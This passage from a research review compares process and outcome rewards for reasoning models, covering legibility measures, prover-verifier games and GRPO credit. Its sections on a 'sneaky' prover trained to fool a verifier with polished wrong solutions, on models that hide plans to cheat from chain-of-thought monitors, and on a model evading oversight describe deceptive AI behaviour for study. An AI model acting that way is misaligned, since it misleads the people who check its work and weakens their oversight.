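| Math-Shepherd PRM | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Human choice | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

Selecting examples with the Math-Shepherd PRM did worse than random selection on all four tests, though some gaps were only one problem. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, which Ye and colleagues also used, matched or beat random selection on all four. None of these filters checked the final answer first, so the experiment doesn't show what step scores add to an answer filter.

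Even a perfect step filter might not raise accuracy. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned models on question-answering examples that all had correct final answers. Some training sets had correct reasoning traces, and others had incorrect ones. Models trained on incorrect traces answered about as accurately as those trained on correct traces, and did better on one dataset, though their intermediate steps were worse. The suggested explanation is that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning, which was possible because the correct and incorrect traces had the same structure.

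## Which training signals leave reasoning easier to read, and how is that measured?

Valid steps are of little use to a reader who can't follow them. *Legibility* is how easily a given reader, human or model, can follow and check the written reasoning. It differs from validity and also from *faithfulness*, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a model has to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. Each of these responses gives the right answer, 5, but has a different defect:

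- **Readable but invalid.** "The hypotenuse is always one longer than the longer leg, so it is 4 + 1 = 5."
- **Valid but unreadable.** A complete derivation in German, for a reader who knows only English.
- **Readable and valid but unfaithful.** The model remembers that 3, 4 and 5 go together, then writes out a calculation with Pythagoras's theorem that played no part in its answer.

The German derivation comes from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Trained models can also produce readable but invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that when problems differ from those in training, even models trained only on valid solutions can write plausible text with correct arithmetic that doesn't derive the answer.

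The evidence on legibility comes from experiments that compare outcome rewards with training signals other than process rewards, such as a reward for convincing a small model, imitation of human solutions, or a reward for keeping to one language. None of the comparisons of process and outcome rewards in the earlier sections tested whether a reader could follow the resulting text.

### Measures of legibility

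The most direct test of readability is to measure how quickly and accurately people judge solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 75 trainers judge solutions to school-level word problems, with a limit of 45 seconds each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each trainer saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The researchers excluded four trainers who did no better than that.

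A strict time limit makes this partly a test of length, because a reader may not finish a long solution even if it is clear. Accuracy also falls if the mistakes become subtler, even when the writing stays the same. Accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct judgment. In the paper's sample task, a solution reaches the right total weight for some animals after stating that "the pink frog is a green toad". The researchers appear to have scored the trainers against the answer key, in which case a trainer who rejected the solution for that sentence would have been marked wrong.

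Readability can be measured with a weaker model in place of a human reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had two small models finish a stronger model's solution from progressively longer beginnings. They call the small models' average accuracy *transfer utility*. This score can be high just because a solution states its answer early, or because the small model can solve the problem unaided. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the text before the answer first appeared, the ranking of the twelve models they tested stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

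Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, hide the question from the small models that read the reasoning, so that they can't solve the problem themselves. These readers see only part of the reasoning and guess which answer it is leading to. A guess counts if it matches the solution's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Stating the answer early still raises the score.

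A third option is to have a strong model grade the text. Emmons and colleagues use two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The prompt for the judge includes these ratings for the triangle problem:

| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
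|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Full derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| A dream in which clouds and a bird supply the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Full derivation, then a false "correction" to 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last response gets full marks because its final answer is still 5 and it contains the necessary reasoning, even though it later rejects that reasoning. Emmons and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want to test whether a human could find the reasoning a model needed. They leave validity and faithfulness to other tests.

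The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected severe damage, such as encoded text or missing paragraphs. But it gave five reasoning models average legibility scores between 97.3 and 99.9 per cent, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead left the ranking unchanged but lowered the score of the weakest model, Qwen3 235B, from 97.3 to 93.6, a drop larger than the whole range of the first judge's scores. A strong judge may also overlook missing steps that a person would need to see, as in Mittal and Arike's tests.

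Simpler measures check for mixed languages or nonsense, or count words. The share of text in the right language is easy to compute, but fluent nonsense in that language would get a perfect score. Results from English questions may not apply to other languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in eight languages. The model reasoned in the language of the question for English and Chinese, but not for others such as Arabic, French and Swahili.

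Nonsense is harder to define. Sullivan and Koller reprint part of GPT-5's internal reasoning, recorded by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The phrase "Ear illusions" appears in it without explanation. A reader would call this nonsense, although it might still be useful to the model. A judge looking for strange words would also miss a page of fluent filler.

Length and step count are the easiest measures to compute and the easiest to misinterpret. As Roytburg and colleagues point out, a response consisting only of "the answer is 5" is as short as possible and never repeats itself or changes direction, but it contains no reasoning. Of their twelve models, Kimi-K2-Thinking produced some of the longest and most repetitive reasoning but had the highest transfer utility, while Magistral-Small produced some of the shortest and had the lowest. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*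 also reports that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. However, a person with only 45 seconds to read the reasoning may well prefer a shorter text.

The training examples affect length too. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models trained on solutions that worked out only the necessary quantities did the same in 99.9 per cent of their own solutions. When the training solutions worked out every quantity in the problem, the share fell to 40 per cent on problems with 15 operations. A difference in length between two models may therefore come from their training examples rather than the reward.

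### A reward for convincing a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions that a much smaller *verifier* could judge. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had used about a thousandth as much pre-training compute. Training alternated between the two:

1. The verifier learned to predict from a written solution whether its answer was right.
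2. The prover learned two roles, selected by the prompt. In the helpful role it earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that did.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, joined the verifier's training data, so that a trick that had worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

The verifier is in effect a small ORM, since it learns from the answer key and scores whole solutions. The reward therefore combines two outcome signals and contains no step labels. An ORM's score added nothing to accuracy in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but here its purpose is to make solutions easier to check. A small verifier probably can't solve the harder problems itself, so the prover has to write solutions that the verifier can follow.

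The rule for combining the signals is unusual. Let V′ be the verifier's score minus the average for the group. In the helpful role, the reward is

R = V′ if the answer is right and V′ > 0,
R = −V′ if the answer is wrong and V′ > 0,
R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0.

The researchers also tried an outcome gate, which gives a right answer the verifier's score and a wrong answer −2. The table applies both rules to the coin rollouts, treating the earlier step scores as the verifier's scores.

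| Rollout | V′ | Main reward | Outcome gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, 0.9) | +0.325 | +0.325 | 0.9 |
| B (right, 0.4) | −0.175 | −1 | 0.4 |
| C (wrong, 0.8) | +0.225 | −0.225 | −2 |
| D (wrong, 0.2) | −0.375 | −1 | −2 |

Under the main reward, C's convincing wrong answer gets a higher reward than B's unconvincing right one. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because training went better when the reward put convincingness first. With the outcome gate, the helpful and sneaky roles soon developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise these styles instead of detecting errors. They did not test the gate with people, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether an outcome gate keeps reasoning readable.

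### What the trainers could check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model on outcome reward alone. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways within one response. Later in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. Trainers became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on questions the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that trainers made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

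When the reward included the verifier, trainers judged the final solutions about as well as they judged the starting model's. But the model's accuracy improved only half as much as it did with outcome reward, according to OpenAI's summary. The researchers call this shortfall a *legibility tax*.

The test did not hold accuracy fixed. The outcome-only solutions came from two points in training, after 3,000 and 7,000 updates. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped earlier, with a less accurate but more readable model, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. An outcome-only model with the same accuracy as the helpful prover might have been nearly as readable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of stopping at a lower accuracy.

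Verifier size also mattered. Training behaved similarly with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable with one that had used a ten-thousandth. One of the resulting models, asked for the age of somebody's father, wrote sentence after sentence about introducing "useful notations" and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause of either problem.

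### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could make the first model's reasoning readable. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver on outcome reward, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions, without changing the final answer, so that a smaller verifier could check them.

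| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school problems, % |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6 |
| Solver, outcome reward | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Single model trained in a prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator lost about one problem in 1,024. Kim and Lee observed that its text became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people found it easier to follow. They also point out that the single model's low result may exaggerate the tax, because that model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

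Their reward is meant to discourage convincing translations of wrong answers, but it favours them over unconvincing ones. A translation that scores above the group's average receives −v′, where v′ is the verifier's normalised score, and any other translation receives −2. With four translations per question, v′ can't exceed about 1.7, so an above-average translation always receives a higher reward than a below-average one. The formula discourages convincing translations only within the above-average group, where the most convincing receive less than the moderately convincing.

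Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, as it did 99.8 per cent of the time. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense. The translator could replace a guess with a sound derivation, which wouldn't show the reader how the solver found the answer. That would be fine for a textbook, but someone checking a model for bad intentions needs the original reasoning.

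### Outcome reward against human solutions

Sullivan and Koller come closest to comparing process and outcome supervision on legibility. They trained each of three small base models on GSM8K five times with an outcome reward and five times by imitation of worked solutions. Imitation teaches every step, as it did in DeepMind's early experiment, but it isn't a process reward. Because the two methods ended at different accuracies, Sullivan and Koller also compared versions of similar accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues had not done.

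The legibility columns give the area between the two methods' curves. Each curve plots how often three small readers guessed the answer from a given fraction of the text. A negative number means the outcome-trained model's text was harder to follow.

| Base model | Accuracy, outcome reward, % | Accuracy, imitation, % | Legibility gap, best versions | Legibility gap, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
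| Llama-3.2-1B | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79 | 63 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

In one example, a Llama model trained on outcome reward treated the cost of grooming a dog as the price of the dog, which the problem didn't give. Separate outcome-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's text than separate imitation-trained runs were, which suggests that each run developed its own patterns.

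Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how much each had to learn. Before training, Qwen often answered correctly and then kept writing new questions, so it mostly needed to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems, and the researchers argue that learning new ways to solve them also led to new ways of writing. This is plausible, but it rests on three models from different families, only one of which stayed legible. Familiarity could also explain part of the gap. GSM8K is widely used, and if the small readers had seen its solutions in training, imitations of those solutions would be easy for them to continue.

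The paper also contains a proof that seems to make readable reasoning incompatible with the highest accuracy. It defines *language drift* as

LD(π) = 𝔼ₓ [ KL( P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ],

where P is how people would reason and answer, π is how the model does, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart the two distributions are. Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift also limits the expected reward, and conclude that developers may have to accept more drift to keep improving their models.

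But this definition includes the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a model gets it wrong 1 per cent of the time but otherwise writes exactly as they do. Its drift is 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.14. If its error rate falls to one in a million, the drift rises to 1.06, and it goes to infinity as the error rate approaches zero, even though the text for each answer is as human as before. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, so the theorem doesn't show that readable reasoning reduces accuracy. That has to be tested by experiment, and theirs did not test it.

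### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tested how rewarding one narrow kind of readability affects performance. Its outcome-trained R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company added a reward for language consistency when training the later R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without this reward. Language consistency declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

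The harm DeepSeek reported from limiting drift is small and absent in mathematics, though Sullivan and Koller cite it as evidence that limiting drift harms performance. Keeping to one language restricts a model's words without requiring any change to its argument, so making every step easy to check could harm performance much more. Solutions can also be illegible without a change of language, as Kirchner and colleagues saw.

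### What process-reward studies recorded instead

The studies of hybrid rewards measured accuracy and sometimes checked whether the steps were valid. They describe the writing mostly by length and step count, and the results differ. Responses became shorter with ReCode and longer with PAPO, while *ScalePRM*'s model split its steps and PURE's merged them. These changes followed from what each scorer or formula happened to reward, so there is little reason to expect a process reward to improve legibility merely because it scores the steps.

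PROF's test with sampled continuations is more relevant because it resembles transfer utility, but Ye and colleagues did not use it to compare how well weaker readers understood the solutions.

Roytburg and colleagues found that scores from open-source reward models diverged from transfer utility, so training a model to raise those scores might not help a weaker reader at all. Transfer utility also had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.39) across their twelve models. They conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest, which fits GPT-OSS-120B, first in accuracy and eleventh in transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third in transfer utility. The models also differ in size, data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training signal.

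### Why better-looking reasoning may be no truer

A grader that reads a solution can reward only what appears in the text. Complete sentences, explicit transitions and a confident conclusion can raise a solution's score whether or not the argument is sound, and a model may learn to produce these more easily than it learns better mathematics. Suppose a grader catches 80 per cent of wrong solutions when they are clumsily written but only 50 per cent when they are polished. Polishing a wrong solution without correcting it then raises its chance of acceptance from 20 to 50 per cent.

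For example, one problem has two flatmates splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The sneaky prover's solution explains each operation in full sentences, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concludes that the flatmates need four gallons instead of three, and that each owes $100 instead of $75. In a pilot test, ten trainers became worse at spotting such errors as training progressed. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

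Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. They stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20 per cent. The verifiers generally became harder to fool over successive rounds, but the same pilot found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions.

Even an outcome gate would reward a polished explanation of a correct answer that the model had guessed or remembered, so it does not prevent unfaithful reasoning. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their legibility and coverage scores because a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it, a related problem known as Goodhart's law.

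### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The risk is greater when developers read a model's reasoning to detect misconduct. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat on a test, the model can improve its reward either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. If it only stops mentioning it, the cheating continues and developers lose the evidence in its reasoning. One precaution is to let graders see the model's final output but not its chain of thought, so that training never directly rewards reasoning for how it looks.

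A rule against grading the chain of thought is hard to enforce in a large training system. OpenAI disclosed in a post that graders had mistakenly seen the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models, but argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor them. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

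Process rewards conflict with the precaution by design, because a PRM has to read the reasoning to score it. Even a filter selects reasoning by its PRM score. A developer who wants both could apply the process reward only to the solution shown to the user and train the private reasoning on outcomes, much as Kim and Lee separate the translator from the solver.

Outcome reward puts no direct pressure on the reasoning text, but the text may still become less informative. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did not appear to reduce monitorability much. In September 2026, however, the technology news site TNW (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Reports that OpenAI deliberately limited what outsiders could see to improve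 the model remain unconfirmed, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting". Outcome reward may not have caused the drop in monitorability, because much else may have changed between the two models.

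## Do the gains survive in larger models and longer training?

One of the smallest models showed one of the largest accuracy gains from process rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The model solved 53.75 per cent of the test problems after training with outcome reward alone and 63.73 per cent with process reward alone. Most hybrids gained two to five points on models with 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek gave up on PRMs while developing R1, which has 671 billion. These experiments differ in much more than model size, so size may not explain the apparent trend.

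### Ten points on half a billion parameters

For the small model, a program computed the process reward without a PRM by comparing the calculations in each response with those in GSM8K's worked solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the solution. In one problem, crepe paper has to go around a 20-by-15-foot rectangle. The outcome-trained model multiplied the sides and answered 300, while the process-trained model added them and answered 70.

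The outcome-only model had no access to the worked solutions, so part of the ten-point gap may come from the extra information in them. The "process-only" reward also partly depends on the outcome, because the last calculation in a worked solution normally produces the answer.

| Process weight | Accuracy, % | Valid traces | Steps matching the solution | Deviation from the solution's length, in steps |
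|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.13 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |
| 0.1 | 49.30 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 57.40 | – | – | – |
| 0.9 | 61.10 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| 1 (process only) | 63.73 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |

In the paper's table, process-only training produced the fewest valid traces of the four conditions, and its solution lengths deviated most from the reference. This contradicts the abstract's claim that process-only training yields more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference. It also had the lowest share of matching steps, even though the reward was for matching steps. These three measures rest on only 45 questions, so 0.22 means 10 valid traces and 0.40 means 18. The difference between process-only training and the 0.9 hybrid, which had 27 valid traces, is too large to blame on the choice of questions. A small outcome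 weight may therefore have kept the reasoning valid while lowering accuracy by 2.6 points, but each condition had only one training run.

A process weight of 0.1 gave a worse result than no process reward. The researchers interpret this as a conflict between the two signals, but GRPO's arithmetic makes that hard to believe. When all five answers in a group are right or all are wrong, only the step scores differ, and GRPO ignores their scale, so the update is the same as with process reward alone. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a weight of 0.1 barely changes the outcome-only advantages. The hybrid should therefore behave like a mixture of the two pure rewards, yet it scored more than four points below the worse of them. This suggests that single runs can vary considerably, and if chance can produce a difference that large, the ten-point gap is less certain too.

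The untrained model scored 33.13 per cent when it was not allowed to write out any reasoning, so some of the improvement over that score may come simply from writing out the steps.

### What DeepSeek reported

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
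- A PRM inevitably leads to reward exploitation, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found that PRMs were good at reranking finished answers and guiding search. But it judged their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning too limited to justify the extra compute.

This is an account of experience, not a controlled comparison. DeepSeek published no accuracy figures for training with and without a PRM, and did not specify how the step scores entered the reward or which model it was training. The attempt came early in the project, when the company was also experimenting with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models, so it may not have involved the largest model. DeepSeek adds that the failure does not mean PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

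The account shows that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without step rewards. R1-Zero, the version trained without worked examples, reached 95.9 per cent on MATH-500 and 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024. The account offers little evidence on whether a gate or filter would have improved those scores. The direct comparisons cover only much smaller models, and the largest on which PAPO beat outcome reward had 14 billion parameters.

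### Less room for improvement

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so a better reward has fewer to correct. Four designs from earlier sections allow a rough test of this explanation because their developers applied the same method to both the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. The table shows the gain over outcome reward alone, in points, and that gain as a share of the outcome-only model's errors.

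| Method | Test | Gain, 1.5B | Gain, 7B | Errors removed, 1.5B | Errors removed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Average of five tests | 2.7 | 5.0 | 5% | 10% |
| PROF, better version | Average of five tests | 3.0 | 1.8 | 5% | 4% |
| PRPO | 500 MATH problems | 3.2 | 2.2 | 8% | 7% |
| PROGRS | MATH-500 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21% | 19% |

PROF, PRPO and PROGRS gained less on the larger model but removed about the same share of errors, as one would expect if the larger model had less left to correct. PURE seems to have gained more on the larger model, but it gained less there when AMC 2023 is excluded. The evidence covers only a fivefold difference in model size, and one point on MATH-500 is five problems. Gao and colleagues' weighted sum gained less than one point of greedy accuracy even on their smallest model, so its gain had little room to shrink with size.

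A lack of room for improvement can't explain weak results on tests that remain difficult. R1-Zero, for example, solved only 17 per cent of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench, so a hybrid has plenty of room to do better.

A related explanation is that outcome reward works better on stronger models. A weak model often gets every rollout in a group wrong, and then only step scores can separate better attempts from worse ones. DeepSeek's early 7- and 16-billion-parameter models gained little on AIME from reinforcement learning and became repetitive as their responses grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially.

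*DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to model capacity, but results in its appendix suggest that size is not the only factor. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates without a PRM. Its developers' instruction-tuned version scored 7.9 per cent. Outcome reward probably needs a starting model that succeeds often enough, as large models usually do and specialised small ones may. If so, outcome reward alone would be a stronger baseline for large models, but DeepSeek trained no hybrid versions of these models, so any effect on the hybrids' advantage is conjecture.

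### Compute that the baseline did not get

Singh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that unequal compute can create an apparent gain. They cut each response at five places, sample continuations from each cut, and reward each segment by the change in success rate between its start and its end. Fifty updates with this step reward used as many tokens as 584 updates with outcome reward alone, so the step reward's small lead at equal numbers of updates became a large deficit at equal tokens.

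Counting tokens is somewhat unfair to this method, because generating continuations in large batches takes less time per token than training on responses. The researchers therefore also compared the methods at equal training time, although they had not planned to. The next table shows how far the step reward trailed outcome reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over twelve seeds.

| Continuations per cut | Deficit at equal tokens, points | Deficit at equal training time, points |
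|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

Fewer continuations gave noisier scores but better results for the compute, and even the version that used the least compute lost on both measures. The study also tested the same method on models of different sizes. At equal tokens, the deficit with four continuations was 8.0 points on Qwen3-0.6B, 9.1 on Qwen3-1.7B and 10.0 on Qwen3-4B. The increase may be noise, since each model had only three seeds, but nothing suggests the reward becomes more worthwhile in larger models. In a separate set of 43 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, no version of the step reward beat the average gain from outcome reward.

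These results apply to reward methods that generate new continuations during training. PROF, which uses an existing PRM, still outperformed GRPO at matched compute. The compute needed to run a fixed PRM also matters less as the trained model grows. Ye and colleagues count 20 units per question for PROF's generation and training, plus 8 for scoring if the PRM and the model are the same size.

| Trained model | PRM | Scoring, units | Scoring as a share of the total |
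|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7B | 37 | 65% |
| 7B | 7B | 8 | 29% |
| 70B | 7B | 0.8 | 4% |

This assumes that the compute needed for scoring grows in proportion to the size of the PRM. Scoring overhead could therefore inflate the gains reported for small models, but it gives little reason to expect step rewards to fail in large ones, unless a large model needs an equally large PRM to judge it. The relative overhead of continuations doesn't shrink as the trained model grows, because that model has to write them.

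### Scorers that fall behind the model

There is direct evidence that PRMs misjudge text unlike their training data. The PRM in PURE accepted repetitive responses that it had not learned to recognise, and Math-Shepherd's PRM did worse than random choice at selecting among long reasoning traces. When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues removed their correction for fluent wrong answers, accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 35.1 to 30.8 per cent.

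Strong reasoning models also write much longer responses. On competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, and more than 18,000 on difficult ones, while GPT-4o's entire responses averaged 711 tokens. A PRM scoring such long responses must either penalise or excuse wrong steps that the model later corrects, which rarely appear in short worked solutions. This could plausibly make PRMs less useful for large reasoning models. Testing this would require training models of several sizes against the same PRM.

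Two recent scaling studies varied the scorer instead. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained PRMs on a mixture of step labels and outcome labels. Results improved as the PRM grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and at every size the mixture beat step labels alone. When the researchers kept the step labels fixed and increased the outcome data from an equal amount to nine times as much, accuracy after reinforcement learning with the resulting PRM rose from about 63.2 to 65.8 per cent. Better scorers can evidently still improve training, and adding outcome labels is an easy way to get them.

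*DRT* (2026), which trains models to reason about text and images together, found that the judge's size mattered less when it had reference steps to compare against. Models trained with judges of 14 billion parameters or more came within one point of the accuracy reached with a 235-billion-parameter judge, and only the model trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge fell further behind. The small GSM8K model also learned from reference steps, so its large gain may be due more to good information about the steps than to its size.

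Outdated scores can't explain every failure, though. Singh and colleagues estimated their step reward from the current model's own continuations, so its scores could not become outdated. They also compared its updates with an independent estimate of the update that would most improve accuracy, using a cosine, where 1 means that two updates point the same way. With a heavily weighted step reward, the cosine stayed at 0.97 or above while greedy accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent. The model's word choices became much more random and it drifted far from its starting point. With a low weight, training remained stable, but accuracy stayed within three points of the accuracy reached with outcome reward after the same number of updates.

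### Step credit that GRPO already assigns

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that outcome-only GRPO effectively gives different steps of a response different credit when several rollouts begin with the same words. In the coin example, A answers correctly and gets an advantage of +1, while C answers wrongly and gets −1. If both describe their first weighing in identical words, the two advantages cancel out on those words, so training changes only what follows.

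In general, suppose a set S of rollouts shares an opening. The total credit for that opening is

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) / σ = |S| · (r̄_S − r̄) / σ,

where the sum runs over the rollouts in S, |S| is their number and r̄_S is their average reward. For example, let half of eight rollouts be right, so that r̄ and σ are both 0.5. If four rollouts share an opening and three of those are right, r̄_S is 0.75. Each copy of the opening in effect gets an advantage of +0.5, and the four copies together get +2. This is the same credit that the opening would earn from a process reward based on four sampled continuations. The proof assumes that GRPO makes one update per batch and weights all tokens equally.

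Shared openings are common. With six rollouts per question, only 12 of 6,700 groups had none, and with 36 rollouts every group had some. But a single shared word is enough to count, so these figures are weak evidence of how much useful credit the steps receive. Sullivan and Koller also found that the shared part of the responses grew substantially during training. That could make explicit step scores less valuable later in a run, but the experiments did not include such scores.

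Two rollouts that take the same first step in different words do not share the hidden credit for it. Once a rollout diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens all get the same credit, and in a long response these tokens include most of the later reasoning. Like any score from sampled continuations, the credit measures whether the continuations succeed rather than whether the reasoning is valid.

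Singh and colleagues' measurements are also evidence against the idea that GRPO makes explicit step rewards redundant. Outcome-only GRPO can only reweight whole responses. The part of the continuation reward's update that no reweighting could reproduce was 86 to 95 per cent as large as the whole update. It also pointed in a useful direction, with an average cosine of 0.84. The step reward thus contained information that GRPO lacked, but not enough to justify generating the continuations.

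Sullivan and Koller used their analysis to modify GRPO. Their version, λ-GRPO, divides the credit for each token by the number of rollouts that share it, so a shared opening counts only once. They consider the original weighting a flaw because it can suppress an opening that leads to one excellent answer and several bad ones. This is debatable, since counting every rollout also makes the update follow the average reward. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests, with and without a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

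| Model | Drift penalty | Untrained | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | No | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

λ-GRPO gained 7.4 and 3.5 points on the Qwen model without any step scores, as much as many hybrids gain with them. However, the first of these baselines was worse than no training at all, and adding the drift penalty improved ordinary GRPO by 5.6 points. An ordinary training setting can thus matter as much as the choice between outcome and process reward.

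### What outcome data can teach in theory

The proof by Jia and colleagues that outcomes are nearly as informative as step feedback works by turning one into the other. It starts with a fixed set of responses and their total rewards. A regression finds step rewards whose sums match those totals, and an ordinary training method then uses the estimated step rewards. With H steps and n responses, the error in estimating how well a new policy would perform is at most of the order of

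H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n ),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. Doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as much data for the same guarantee.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows with an example where such a penalty comes from. Each of H steps offers two options, and the better one adds slightly more to the expected total. The learner receives only a random outcome of 0 or H, which equals that total on average. Suppose the better option adds 0.2 more and the data contain both options equally often. With 10 steps, the learner needs about 10,000 responses before the measured difference between the options at one step reaches twice its standard error. With 20 steps, it needs about 40,000.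 Step rewards would reveal the better option immediately. An answer checker is less noisy than this random outcome because it always gives the same response the same verdict, but that verdict still depends on all the other steps.

The coverage term C is a bigger problem for language models. Suppose a task has 20 choices between two options, each option appears half of the time in the data, and a new policy always picks the right one. If only the current choice matters at each step, C is 2. But a language model's state is the whole text so far, and only one response in 2²⁰, or about a million, contains all 20 right choices, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this reduction to whole-response coverage when they discuss another training method, direct preference optimisation. Process supervision depends on the same C, so the theorem still holds, but with C this large, neither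 process nor outcome supervision has a useful guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward, so both methods optimise the same objective. It doesn't cover a process reward that penalises flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer, because the outcome contains no information about those flaws.

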